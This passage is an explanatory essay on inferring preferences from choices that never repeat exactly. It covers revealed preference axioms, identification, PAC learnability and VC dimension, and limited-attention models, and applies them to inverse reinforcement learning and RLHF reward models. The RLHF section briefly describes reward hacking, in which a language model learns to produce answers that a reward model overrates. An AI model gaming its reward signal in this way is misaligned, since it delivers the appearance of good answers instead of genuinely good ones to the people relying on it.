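# Inferring values from behavior when no choice situation repeats exactly

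## What choices reveal, and what is lost when none repeats

Revealed preference is a method in economics for inferring what people want from what they choose. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to study consumers without first measuring their utility, which nobody could observe. A single choice cannot conflict with anything, so testing whether a person chooses consistently takes at least two choices with something in common. Real situations differ in many ways, including the time of day, the weather, the other options and the chooser's mood. How much one can still infer when no situation repeats exactly is an old question in choice theory. It is now also a practical problem for AI developers, who train models on human demonstrations and judgments that mostly occur once.

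### Menus, frames and choice functions

Mara buys a drink most afternoons at the café under her office. Her *choice situation* is everything present when she chooses, including what the café has, how the board lists it, the hour, and whether she slept badly. The *menu* is the set of options she can have, such as tea, coffee and juice. A *frame* is a feature of the presentation that the analyst assumes doesn't affect what the drinks are worth to her, such as which drink the board lists first, or whether the barista starts making tea unless she objects. The heat of the day is part of the situation but not a frame, since cold juice is worth more to her in July. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, represent a choice context as a pair consisting of the set of feasible options and a parameter for whatever else about the surroundings might matter. Their examples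 for the parameter include defaults, background music, room temperature, and whether the chooser is drunk.

A *choice function* gives the drink Mara would take from each possible menu. If X is the finite set of all options, the function c assigns to each nonempty menu S drawn from X one element c(S) of S. (Many papers let c return several options when they tie, but single answers keep the examples short.) An economist sees c only on the menus that came up, and asks whether some ranking of the options would produce those choices if Mara always took the highest-ranked drink available. A ranking inferred this way is her revealed preference, and it rests on the assumption that she does choose by a ranking.

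### WARP and the strong axiom

The basic test is the weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP: if a person picks x when y is available, she never picks y from another menu that contains x. Suppose Mara picks tea when a café offers tea and coffee, but coffee when it offers tea, coffee and juice. Her choices violate WARP, and no ranking of the three drinks accounts for both.

If a menu of tea and juice replaces the full board, no two drinks appear together on more than one menu, so Mara cannot violate WARP. She can still be inconsistent. If she takes juice, her choices form a circle, with tea above coffee, coffee above juice and juice above tea. The strong axiom, which Hendrik Houthakker published in 1950, extends WARP to such chains. It requires that if a series of choices leads from x down to y, she never picks y when x is available.

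De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Bounded Rationality and Limited Datasets*, describe a simple procedure that checks the strong axiom for any finite record and builds the ranking at the same time. The analyst finds an option that the person has never chosen over any other, puts it at the bottom of the ranking, and repeats with the remaining options. If Mara took tea from the menu of tea and juice, she has never chosen juice over another drink, so juice goes at the bottom. She has chosen coffee only over juice, so coffee goes next and tea goes on top. In the circular record, she has chosen each drink over another one, so the procedure stops at its first step and no ranking exists. When several options qualify for the same place, it does not matter which one the analyst takes first.

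Textbooks often use WARP alone. Schenone (2023) restates the classical result that WARP makes the revealed preference complete and transitive and makes it account for the choices. The result requires a rich enough collection of menus, as Mara's circle shows. If she also chose from all three drinks at once, whichever one she took would contradict one of her earlier choices from a pair, violating WARP. Without that menu in the record, one has to follow the chain of choices to find the circle. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, give the congruence axiom, a version for chains that also allows ties. They cite Marcel Richter's 1966 proof that a person's choices satisfy the axiom exactly when some ranking fits them all.

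As Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, when a result has this "if and only if" form, behavior that satisfies the axioms cannot fail any further test of rationality on the same data, because the axioms capture everything rationality implies for those data. But satisfying the axioms does not restrict which objective the chooser pursues, and that objective could be terrible.

### The triviality argument

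So far we have assumed that tea on one day is the same option as tea on another, but sometimes it isn't. Suppose Mara takes coffee in the office kitchen when one tea bag is left, and tea when two are left. If we describe her options only as "tea" and "coffee", she violates WARP, but her choices make sense because she thinks it rude to take the last tea bag. (Amartya Sen's original example, from 1993, has a guest and a fruit tray with a single apple.) The natural fix is to describe the options in more detail, so that "the last tea bag" and "a tea bag with another left" count as different options.

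The axioms set no limit on how much detail an option's description can include, so it can cover the whole situation, as in "tea at the café on Monday", "tea at the café on Tuesday" or "tea at home on Sunday with a cold". No option described this way appears on two menus. WARP and the strong axiom both compare how an option fares on different menus, so they have nothing left to compare. Bhattacharyya and colleagues examine a version in which each option is labelled with its menu, and conclude that violating any of the standard consistency conditions becomes logically impossible.

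Some ranking always fits Mara's choices. Each day's choice places the drink she took above the drinks she left, and because no option appears on more than one day, these comparisons cannot form a cycle. But far too many rankings fit. A working week with three drinks a day gives fifteen labelled options and about 1.3 trillion ways to order them. Whatever Mara drinks, one ordering in 243 agrees with her choices, which leaves about 5.4 billion. None of them predicts what she will take the following Monday, because "tea at the café next Monday" is a new option that her past choices don't cover.

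So the claim that a person chooses by a ranking can be false only relative to a description of the options. Dietrich and List note that the hypothesis is falsifiable, at least once the set of options is fixed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues make the description adjustable by specifying, for each option, which acts of choosing it count as indistinguishable. If all of them do, the result is the ordinary theory, in which taking tea is the same option whether or not it is the last bag. If none do, every choice function satisfies the axioms. An intermediate rule might separate only the last tea bag from the others, and the axioms can still fail under it. They take the rule as given, and how to choose one is disputed. They also agree with Sen that redescribing the options does not answer his main point, that one cannot judge whether a consistency condition is reasonable without knowing what the chooser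 is trying to achieve.

### Four things that can recur

Inferring values from choices requires something in the record to repeat, even though the exact situation never does. That might be the menu, an option, a feature or the person, and what we can compare depends on which of these repeats.

When the *menu* recurs, an observer can compare a person's choices from the same set of options. If a café offers tea and coffee every afternoon for a month, and Mara takes tea on twenty-six days and coffee on four, the record shows how consistently she chooses tea. The menu did not change, so the four coffees must be due to something else, such as the frame, the weather, her mood, or chance. The record doesn't show whether she would choose juice if the café offered it, no matter how many days it covers.

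When *options* recur on different menus, we can compare whether Mara chooses the same drink when the alternatives change. WARP and the strong axiom need this overlap. It also lets us use chains of choices to rank options that never appeared together. If Mara chooses tea over coffee and coffee over juice, we infer that she would choose tea over juice.

*Features* can recur even when the options are new. Suppose the café starts selling iced mint tea. A ranking of the old drinks does not include it, and Dietrich and List count this as a standing weakness of the classical theory, which predicts choices only among options the ranking already covers. They propose that people choose options by their properties, such as whether a yoghurt is low-fat, fruit-flavored, or the cheapest on the shelf. A new drink can then be treated as a new combination of old properties, and the analyst can look at how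 Mara has traded those properties off before, such as cold against sweet. This requires the analyst to list the properties Mara attends to and to assume that they count in the same way in the new situation. Dietrich and List concede that the modeler does not know these properties in advance and can at most infer them from her choices.

When the *person* recurs, one can attribute choices made under different conditions to one set of tastes, provided the tastes last. Suppose the café's till records a tea sold from a menu of tea and coffee, and later a coffee sold from the full board. If Mara bought both, she has violated WARP. If two different customers bought them, the choices show a difference between people and no inconsistency. One cannot tell these cases apart from the till's records if they omit names. When many customers face the same menu, one can also compare the shares who choose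 each drink, but those shares describe the population rather than any one customer.

### Complete data, and identification

Even a person with fixed tastes and a short list of fixed options will never supply a complete record of choices. With n options, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 menus of two or more. De Clippel and Rozen count 26 menus for 5 options, 1,013 for 10, and 32,752 for 15. At one drink a day, Mara would need almost three years to get through every menu that can be made from ten drinks, and about ninety years for fifteen. Outside the laboratory, the economist does not choose the menus either. Andrews observes that the number of menus is not a serious obstacle when studying a language model, which can answer many synthetic choice problems cheaply. It is still an obstacle when studying the people whose values such a model is supposed to learn.

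Unobserved menus are not a serious problem when someone chooses by a ranking. Fifteen drinks make only 105 pairs, and a ranking that fits the observed menus predicts a choice from all the others. De Clippel and Rozen show that observed choices cannot always be extended this way under some theories of imperfect choice, including one in which people overlook options. A record can satisfy such a theory's conditions on every observed menu even though no complete choice function under the theory agrees with it. A test based only on the observed menus would then wrongly count the record as consistent with the theory.

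Missing menus are one kind of ignorance, which more observations of the right sort would remedy. *Identification* concerns a different kind. An unknown quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given type would determine it exactly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) frames the question as whether the data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would look the same to an observer. Suppose the café only ever offers Mara a choice between tea and coffee or between tea and juice, and she always takes tea. However long we watch, we can't learn how she ranks coffee against juice. We would learn more about that ranking from one afternoon when the café offered only coffee and juice.

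Identification can also be partial, meaning that the data narrow the unknown only to a set of possible values. When the set shrinks to a single value, economists call it point identification. Rawat takes an example from work on how sellers learn demand. If a customer buys a product at $80 and refuses it at $120, its value to her is between those prices. However often the seller repeats those two prices, the range stays $40 wide, but a new price of $100 would halve it.

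Choices can identify a ranking without identifying the numbers behind it. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and juice lead to the same choices as 300, 2 and 1, so Mara's picks from menus do not show how much more she likes tea than the other drinks. Andrews notes that the same is true of shoppers with budgets, since many utility functions can fit one finite record of their purchases.

### How AI systems learn from people

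AI developers run into these problems because they often cannot write down what they want. In chess, the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. No such formula exists for cleaning a table or answering a medical question well, so developers infer the goal from human behavior.

One source is demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing the task. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways to use them. Imitation learning copies how the demonstrator's actions depend on the situation, without assuming that those actions were good. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator was pursuing some reward, infers that reward, and then trains a system to pursue it, including in situations the demonstrations never covered. Rawat and Rust describe how closely this method matches a branch of econometrics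 that infers preferences from sequences of choices. Both fields face an identification problem because many reward functions explain the same behavior. In the extreme case, every action has the same reward, so anything the demonstrator did was optimal.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate which routes travelers prefer, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Hardly any two of those trips can have had the same start, destination, hour and traffic, but features of the routes, such as distance, hills, safety and scenery, did recur.

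The other source is judgments. For large language models the predominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rawat describes in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on a small set of good example answers. They then collect comparisons: the model produces two answers to a prompt, and a person says which is better. These comparisons train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

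1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

so that equal scores mean even odds and a lead of one point means about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded judgments are as probable as possible. In the last stage the language model learns to produce answers that score well, under a penalty for straying far from where it started. Without the penalty it finds answers that the reward model overrates, a failure known as reward hacking.

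The formula contains only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Rawat shows what this leaves undetermined with a toy decision about whether to keep or replace an engine. Keeping is worth 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and replacing is worth −0.5 at either. The rewards he recovers under one standard normalization preserve both gaps between keeping and replacing, 1.5 and 0.7. But they put keeping at 0.24 for low mileage and 0.30 for high mileage, which reverses the true order. No number of comparisons within each mileage level would reveal the mistake. Likewise, when a reward model scores an answer to a cooking question above an answer to a legal one, no comparison supports that ranking.

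Most prompts get one judgment or a handful. Human judgments cost money, and repeating one on an old prompt uses money that could have paid for one on a new prompt. Developers have reason to prefer covering more prompts, because the finished system will receive ones that nobody anticipated. Cost is also one reason some developers replace human judges with another model or a short list of written principles, as Rawat recounts.

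The resulting record resembles Mara's week with a date on every drink. Each answer is written for one prompt and seldom appears under another, so menus do not repeat and options do not carry over from one prompt to another. Judges who compare three or more answers to one prompt in pairs can still contradict themselves by ranking the answers in a circle. With only one pair per prompt, no circle can form, and some assignment of scores fits any set of verdicts, however careless. One annotator may judge many prompts, but standard practice pools everyone's comparisons into a single score. The reward model therefore has to rely on features, treating answers to different prompts as alike in some respects, and it learns in training what counts as alike.

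## The case for learning a stable preference from one-off choices

The most optimistic position is that an observer does not need repetition. If Mara has one lasting ranking of drinks, or one lasting way of weighing their features, then every choice she makes is evidence about it. A menu she will never see again is as useful as one she sees every day, and may be more useful, because someone who follows a fixed ranking makes the same choice whenever a menu recurs, so the observer learns nothing new from the repeat.

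Suppose the café makes lemonade with varying amounts of sugar. Each day it offers Mara two glasses, with amounts it has never used before, and she takes the one closer to her ideal. If she picks a 20-gram glass over a 30-gram one, her ideal is below the midpoint, 25 grams. Each choice shows which side of a midpoint her ideal is on, so after a hundred days we know which two neighboring midpoints it lies between. We can then predict her next choice unless the new midpoint falls between those two. If the café draws every pair at random from the same distribution, the chance of this is at most 2 in 101. The new midpoint would have to be the closest of the 101 to her ideal from above or from below, and each midpoint is equally likely to be the closest on a given side.

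### PAC learning and VC dimension

Computer scientists call a guarantee of this kind *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, learning. Salant's *On the learnability of majority rule* (2007) applies it to choices. The observer starts with a class of possible choice rules, one of which is Mara's. Pairs of options are drawn independently from a probability distribution that the observer need not know. After seeing which option Mara chooses from each pair, the observer adopts any rule in the class that fits all her choices. The rule's error is the probability that it wrongly predicts Mara's choice from a new pair drawn from the same distribution.

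A class is PAC-learnable if, for every tolerance ε and every risk δ, some number of examples is enough to keep the error to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number must be enough whichever rule in the class Mara follows and whatever distribution the pairs are drawn from. The tolerance ε allows for rare pairs missing from the sample, while δ allows for an unlucky sample, such as one that consists of the same few pairs repeated.

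How many examples this takes depends on how flexible the class is. A class *shatters* a set of pairs if, for every possible combination of answers to those pairs, the class contains a rule that gives exactly those answers. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set the class shatters, or infinite if there is no largest set. In the lemonade example the VC dimension is 1, because the rules can give both possible answers to one pair but not all four combinations of answers to two pairs. If the midpoints are 25 and 40 grams, for example, no rule chooses the smaller amount from the first pair and the larger amount from the second, since the ideal would have to be both below 25 and above 40.

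In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) explain the VC dimension as a measure of how hard a theory is to refute. Alice, a theorist, designs a questionnaire of paired choices. Bob, a journal editor, suspects that she picked questions her theory could explain however people answered. If the theory shatters the questionnaire, meaning that it can explain every possible set of answers, Bob is right and the results are no evidence for the theory. If the questionnaire has more questions than the theory's VC dimension, at least one set of answers would refute the theory.

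The connection with prediction is that a theory able to fit any answers to the old questions plus a new one does not constrain the new answer. Basu and Echenique adapt a 1989 theorem by Blumer and colleagues, which implies that, under a technical condition, a class of preferences is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. The number of examples it takes is then of the order of

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

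### Why a ranking is easy to learn

Kalai (2003), in *Learnability and rationality of choice*, proved that choice functions that follow a ranking of N options can be learned from a number of examples proportional to N. He also showed that no class of choice functions that treats all the options alike is easier to PAC-learn.

For choices from pairs, the reason is that rankings have a VC dimension of only N − 1. The questionnaire can be drawn with a dot for each drink and a line for each pair. N − 1 lines can connect all N dots without making a loop, and any answers then fit some ranking, because only a circle of preferences rules out every ranking. N lines must make a loop, and if Mara preferred each drink to the next all the way around it, no ranking would fit her answers. So rankings can shatter some sets of N − 1 pairs but no set of N.

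Someone who chooses arbitrarily from each pair could give any combination of answers, so the VC dimension of arbitrary choice is the full number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2. With a thousand drinks, that is 499,500, compared with 999 for rankings. If we set both ε and δ at 5 percent, the formula gives about 20,000 examples for a ranking, or 4 percent of the pairs, up to a constant factor. With an arbitrary chooser, we learn about only one pair from each answer. To predict 95 percent of the pairs correctly, we would have to see about 90 percent of them and guess the rest.

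An observer can learn to predict choices from limited examples even if the choices are not perfectly consistent. Suppose Mara has three criteria, each of which ranks all the drinks, and from any pair she takes the drink that wins on at least two. She may then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Her criteria act like a three-member committee voting by majority, the case Salant mainly has in mind. Salant shows that in the worst case an observer must see every pair to know all such choices exactly. But the VC dimension grows only in proportion to N, so predicting most of them takes far fewer examples. This advantage disappears with a very large committee, because enough members voting by majority can produce any pattern of pairwise choices, but it returns if every decision has a clear majority.

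### Features in place of options

The number of examples Kalai's theorem requires grows with N, the number of options, so the theorem helps only if the same options keep coming back. If every pair contains two new drinks, N grows by two with each choice and there are never enough examples. The triviality argument can also be put in statistical terms. Basu and Echenique note that with infinitely many options, the class of all rankings has infinite VC dimension, because any answers to pairs that share no option fit some ranking.

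Describing options by their features avoids the problem. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies a chooser whose utility for an option is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose Mara cares about coldness, sweetness and caffeine, with unknown weights a, b and c, and we score each drink out of ten on all three.

| Day | Mara takes | Mara leaves | What follows |
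|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | iced mint tea (9, 2, 0) | orange juice (5, 5, 0) | 4a > 3b |
| Tuesday | iced green tea (6, 4, 2) | latte (1, 4, 6) | 5a > 4c |

On Wednesday the café offers ice water (10, 0, 0) and sweet black tea (1, 3, 4). Mara will take the water if 9a is greater than 3b + 4c, which follows from adding Monday's inequality to Tuesday's. We can therefore predict her choice with certainty, although neither drink has appeared before. We can't yet predict whether she would give up some sweetness for the same amount of caffeine, because weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 fit both days, and so do 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A choice between a sweet drink and a strong one would rule out some of the remaining weights.

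Ge and colleagues show that, with m features and no errors, good predictions require on the order of (m + log(1/δ)) / ε examples. This number does not depend on how many drinks are possible.

This is encouraging for AI developers, because most of their prompts occur only once. A reward model's features can come from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a prompt and an answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that if the score is a weighted sum of ℓ such numbers, the comparisons it can produce have a VC dimension of at most ℓ. The amount of data needed then depends on ℓ, not on the number of possible prompts. But this bound assumes a fixed embedding, and developers often train the embedding along with the weights.

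*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) studies how to pick a good answer from several candidates. Its method learns to tell the good answer from the bad one in a pair, then picks the candidate that wins the most comparisons. Whether a class of reward functions is learnable in this sense depends on its "alignment dimension", which equals the VC dimension of the comparisons it generates.

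We can predict choices well without knowing the weights. Suppose in every pair the café offers, one drink is colder, sweeter and stronger than the other. If Mara likes all three qualities, she always takes that drink, and we can predict every choice without learning anything about how she trades them off. Ge and colleagues use this case to prove that no method can always recover the weights from pairs it did not select, even when the answers contain no errors.

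An observer who can choose the questions does much better. Their method picks each pair so that the answer rules out close to half of the remaining range for one weight, and the number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They observe that RLHF is often closer to this situation, since developers select which pairs to show people. If the answers contain random errors, though, their method corrects for them by repeating each question many times and taking the majority answer.

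### More flexible theories need more data

Expected utility theory has the same structure as Mara's weighted features. Suppose she is choosing between bets on tomorrow's weather that each pay one amount if it rains, another if it is cloudy and another if it is sunny. If she cares only about the average payoff, she weights each amount by how likely she thinks that weather is. Basu and Echenique show that the theory's VC dimension equals the number of possible states of the world, which is three here. With ten states, eleven questions are enough that some pattern of answers would contradict the theory. The number of examples needed to learn someone's preferences grows in proportion to the number of states.

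Expected utility does not describe everyone. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, people prefer bets with known odds in a way that no single set of probabilities can explain. Economists developed looser theories to account for this, such as Choquet expected utility, in which a person's beliefs need not add up as probabilities do. This theory needs a separate number for each combination of states, and its VC dimension grows exponentially with the number of states. Basu and Echenique calculate that it takes more than 250 observations to rule out Alice's trick with ten states, and more than 180,000 with twenty.

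In max–min expected utility, a person considers a set of probability distributions and judges each bet by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. The model's VC dimension is 2 with two states but infinite with three or more, in which case no sample size guarantees good predictions. With two states, such as rain and no rain, the set is a range for the chance of rain, which has only two ends. With three, it is a shape in a plane that can have any number of corners, and each corner can determine the answer to a different question.

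Limiting the number of corners makes the VC dimension finite again. Restrictions can also greatly reduce it. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) finds that the VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of time periods for most standard models of how people discount future payoffs, but in proportion to that number for the most general model. Basu and Echenique's figures assume that people are risk-neutral, and all three would rise without that assumption.

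### Converging on the whole preference

PAC learning concerns predicting choices between the kinds of pairs that tend to come up. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) ask when an experimenter can recover a person's entire preference, including over options the experimenter never offered. They do not assume that the preference follows a particular formula, such as a weighted sum of features. In their statistical model, the experimenter draws pairs at random from a continuous range of options, so the probability of drawing the same pair twice is zero.

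Their earlier version, *Preference Identification* (2017), shows why some structure is still necessary. A natural assumption is continuity, which means that a clear preference for x over y survives small changes to either. If the experimenter could see infinitely many choices, spread over the whole range of options, continuity would determine the rest, but with finite data it reveals almost nothing about them. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the subject always prefers the larger. For any finite set of choices that doesn't involve 0 or 1 themselves, some continuous preference fits them all but ranks 0 above 1. Even if the experimenter always picks a preference that fits every choice so far, she could end up concluding that the subject is indifferent between all options.

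These errors are possible because a continuous preference can change arbitrarily sharply between the points the experimenter has observed. Monotonicity prevents this by requiring preferences to follow some ordering known in advance, such as that more of every good is better. If the subject picks bundle x over bundle y, then anything with more of every good than x is also preferred to anything with less of every good than y, so one choice determines a whole region of comparisons. Under monotonicity and continuity, any preference that fits the data converges to the true one as the experiment grows.

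The later paper replaces monotonicity with a more general pair of conditions. The first, *local strictness*, rules out thick bands of options among which the person is indifferent. The second requires the class of candidate preferences to be closed, meaning that a sequence of candidates cannot converge to something outside it. The paper also allows the person to make mistakes. The experimenter picks the preference that disagrees with the fewest observed choices, and this estimate converges as long as the person is always more likely to take the better option than the worse one. The experimenter does not need to know how often mistakes happen. Ge and colleagues repeat questions to average out mistakes, but the experimenter does not need to do so here, because choices from many similar pairs serve the same purpose.

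Convergence holds even when the VC dimension is infinite. This is consistent with Basu and Echenique's result on max–min preferences because PAC learning requires one sample size that works for every preference in the class and every distribution of questions, while convergence requires only that the error approach zero as choices accumulate. Chambers and colleagues need a finite VC dimension to bound in advance how many choices are required, so convergence alone is of limited use to someone who has to decide when to stop collecting data.

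Utility functions are harder to recover than preferences. In the 2017 version, every preference that fits the data converges to the true preference, but a utility function that fits the data may not converge to the true utility function, so the experimenter has to select one carefully. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) derives error bounds and convergence rates for the utility function itself, assuming that the options are lotteries and that response errors follow a specific model.

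### Which menus to offer

An experimenter who controls the menus can ask how few are needed. Salant cites a result by Ariel Rubinstein that someone who already knows a ranking of N options can convey it in N − 1 examples, by comparing each option with the next one down. Adding a new option to a known ranking takes at most two more examples, one comparing it with the option just above and one with the option just below.

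An experimenter who does not know the ranking needs more menus. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, considers two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighboring options. They lead to different choices only from a menu that contains both options and nothing ranked above them. If the two are at the bottom of the ranking, the only such menu is the pair itself. Any two drinks might be Mara's bottom two, so a list of menus fixed in advance must include every pair to guarantee that it reveals her full ranking, though she only has to choose from each pair once.

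Often an experimenter doesn't need a full ranking. Kumar works out which partial facts about a ranking an experimenter can learn without learning anything else. For each of these facts, there is one set of menus that is enough to reveal it and that every experiment revealing exactly that fact must include. If the café's owner wants to know Mara's favorite drink, provided she likes at least one better than nothing, he needs a single menu with all the drinks and the option of having nothing. If he wants to know every drink she would take over nothing, he needs a separate menu for each drink, offering that drink or nothing. But he cannot learn only her top three from a longer list, because any set of menus that reveals them also reveals something more about her ranking.

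### Where the guarantees stop

All the PAC results measure error on new situations from the same distribution as the old ones. Suppose the midpoint between the café's two lemonades has always been below 30 grams of sugar, and Mara has always taken the sweeter glass. We know her ideal is above every midpoint so far, which is enough to predict her choices at this café almost perfectly. If she moves to a café where the midpoints run from 30 to 60 grams, we may know nothing useful. Salant raises a related concern about independence. A legislature often compares a new proposal with whatever won the previous vote, so its decisions are not a random sample of pairs.

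The same assumption is less secure in RLHF, because training moves the language model away from the kind of answers that people compared. A reward model that predicted their judgments well can be badly wrong about the new answers. Knowing the true weights would solve this, but Ge and colleagues show that a learner may fail to find them when it doesn't choose which pairs are compared. Tests of transfer in people and models therefore provide separate evidence.

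The guarantees also assume that the true preference belongs to the class. If Mara values coldness more on hot days, a fixed weight on coldness is wrong, and the observer has to let it vary with the weather. Each such addition makes the class more flexible. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) counts the free parameters in models of choice among n options. A model with no context effects has n − 1. If each option can raise or lower the appeal of each other option, there are n(n − 1) − 1. If utilities can vary freely from menu to menu, there are (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1. For ten drinks, these come to 9, 89 and 4,097. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to flexibility, since even a one-parameter model can have infinite VC dimension, as Basu and Echenique point out. At the extreme, if each menu may have its own ranking, every choice function is rational, as Kalai, Rubinstein and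 Spiegler observe. They suggest finding the smallest number of rankings that would explain the choices, and trusting the explanation less as that number rises.

Finally, more data corrects for a person's mistakes only if, in each comparison, they usually choose the option they prefer. Suppose Mara prefers tea, but the café lists coffee first, and on most days she orders it without reading further. An estimate that minimizes disagreement with her choices will settle on ranking coffee above tea, however long we watch.

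## The case that inconsistency comes from limited attention

If Mara orders coffee because she stopped reading the board before she reached tea, her order doesn't show that she prefers coffee to tea. Economists who study limited attention still assume that a person has one lasting ranking, but they assume she picks the best option only from her *consideration set*, the options she notices and compares. Her choices can then look inconsistent because she notices different options on different occasions, even though her tastes haven't changed.

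The danger is that limited attention could explain anything. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) credits Daniel Hausman with the point that if consideration sets can take any form, any choices fit any preference. Suppose Mara orders tea every day. She could still prefer juice and coffee if tea is the only drink she ever notices. The same explanation works for any other record of her choices, so we can't infer anything about her preferences unless we assume something about what she notices.

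### Attention filters

The restriction that Masatlioglu and colleagues propose is about what happens when an option disappears. If Mara overlooks a drink, taking it off the menu should not change which drinks she notices. Writing Γ(S) for her consideration set when the menu is S, the condition is that

Γ(S) = Γ(S without y) whenever y is in S but not in Γ(S).

A rule for forming consideration sets that meets this condition is called an *attention filter*. Looking only at the three cheapest suppliers, or at the first page of search results, is an attention filter because removing a product outside that group does not change the group. The condition also holds for someone who decides rationally what to examine by weighing the likely benefit against the effort. If Mara was ignoring both juice and decaf, juice does not become worth examining when decaf runs out. The exception is when people can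 infer something from the menu itself. If flat whites disappear, Mara may guess that the coffee machine is broken and start reading the list of teas, even if she would never have considered a flat white.

With an attention filter, some choices reveal preferences. Suppose Mara chooses drink x from a menu that includes y, but chooses something else when y is removed. If she had overlooked y, removing it would not have changed her consideration set, and x would still have been her best option. Her choice changed, so she must have noticed y. She chose x over it, so she prefers x to y.

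We can apply this to Mara's original violation of WARP. She took tea from a menu of tea and coffee, but coffee from a menu of tea, coffee and juice. Removing juice changed her choice from coffee to tea, so she prefers coffee to juice. We still don't know how she ranks tea against coffee. If she prefers tea, she overlooked it on the longer menu, and if she prefers coffee, she overlooked it on the shorter one.

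Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that if we have Mara's choices from every menu, this rule finds everything they reveal, once we add the comparisons that follow by transitivity. The reason is that any ranking that agrees with those comparisons can explain her choices. Suppose that on each menu she notices only the drink she takes and the drinks ranked below it. Every drink she overlooks is then ranked above her choice. Removing one of these can't have changed her choice, since the rule would then have placed it below. So her attention follows a filter, and the ranking explains every choice she made. Because this works for any such ranking, her choices reveal no further comparisons. The theory therefore fits a complete record exactly when the comparisons do not form a cycle.

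The rule can reverse the ranking we would infer from pairs alone. Suppose Mara takes tea over coffee, tea over juice, and coffee over juice, but takes juice when all three are available. Removing tea changes her choice from juice to coffee, and removing coffee changes it from juice to tea. So juice is her favorite, even though she never chose it from a pair. Juice may be at the bottom of the menu board, and she may read that far only when she sees both tea and coffee and can't decide between them. We can also infer that she overlooked juice each time she took something else from a menu that included it. Without this inference, the café's owner might conclude from slow sales that Mara dislikes juice.

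### Why consistent choices reveal nothing

We learn about Mara's preferences only if her choice changes when a drink she didn't choose disappears. If her choices from every menu satisfy WARP, this never happens, and we can infer nothing about her preferences from the theory. She may compare all the drinks and take her favorite, or she may notice one drink per menu and take it whatever it is. Under the standard theory, we would infer her full ranking from the same record. Masatlioglu and colleagues reply that the standard theory has the same problem, which is hidden by the assumption that she notices everything.

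Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, cite four experiments in which between 33 and 78 percent of subjects chose consistently. They then applied the attention-filter model to experimental data with 45 pairs of options to rank. They could not recover any preferences for 63 percent of subjects, and on average they recovered about one of the 45 comparisons per person.

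They address this by assuming that people notice at least two options on every menu, so that every decision involves some comparison. This revealed at least five preference comparisons for every subject and nine on average, about a third of what they would have recovered by assuming full attention. These additional preferences are only as reliable as the assumption. Of the subjects whose choices fit the original model, fewer than 1 percent failed to fit the stricter one, so the data give little reason to reject the assumption. But they don't confirm it either, because someone who notices only one option on each menu can make the same choices.

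The assumption that people notice at least two options is strongest for pairs, where it means they notice everything. Choices from every pair would then reveal the whole ranking. Masatlioglu and colleagues also suggest looking for evidence of attention outside the choices, such as eye tracking or the logs of online shops. If we know that Mara looked at tea before she ordered coffee, we can infer that she prefers coffee without seeing what she does when tea runs out.

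### When some menus are missing

The basic rule compares menus that differ by one option, and a real record may contain few such pairs. De Clippel and Rozen work out what can be inferred from other menus. Suppose Mara takes apple juice when the café offers apple juice, black tea, decaf and espresso, but takes black tea when it offers only apple juice and black tea. If she had overlooked both decaf and espresso, removing them would not have changed her consideration set, and she would have taken apple juice again. So she noticed at least one of them and prefers apple juice to it, but we can't tell which.

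De Clippel and Rozen generalize this to any violation of WARP. Suppose Mara takes x from menu S and y from menu T, although both menus contain both drinks. Then she must prefer x to some drink that is only in S, or y to some drink that is only in T. Otherwise, she ranks everything that is only in S above x, so she must have overlooked all of it when she took x. She would then also take x from the menu of drinks that S and T share, which she may never have faced. By the same reasoning, she would take y from that shared menu, but she can't take both. De Clippel and Rozen prove that a record is consistent with limited attention exactly when some ranking satisfies every condition of this kind.

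The shared menu matters even though nobody observed it. Here is their example of a record that looks fine until we consider an unobserved menu:

| Menu | Mara takes |
|---|---|
| a, e | e |
| e, f | f |
| a, b, d | d |
| a, d, e | a |
| b, d, e | b |
| b, e, f | e |

Mara's choices from these six menus alone are consistent with an attention filter. We can rank the drinks a, d, e, b, f from best to worst and assume that on each menu she notices the drink she takes and everything ranked below it. The definition of an attention filter applies only when one menu contains another. Here, {a, d, e} contains {a, e}, and {b, e, f} contains {e, f}. In both cases Mara noticed the drink that is missing from the smaller menu, so the definition allows her attention to change.

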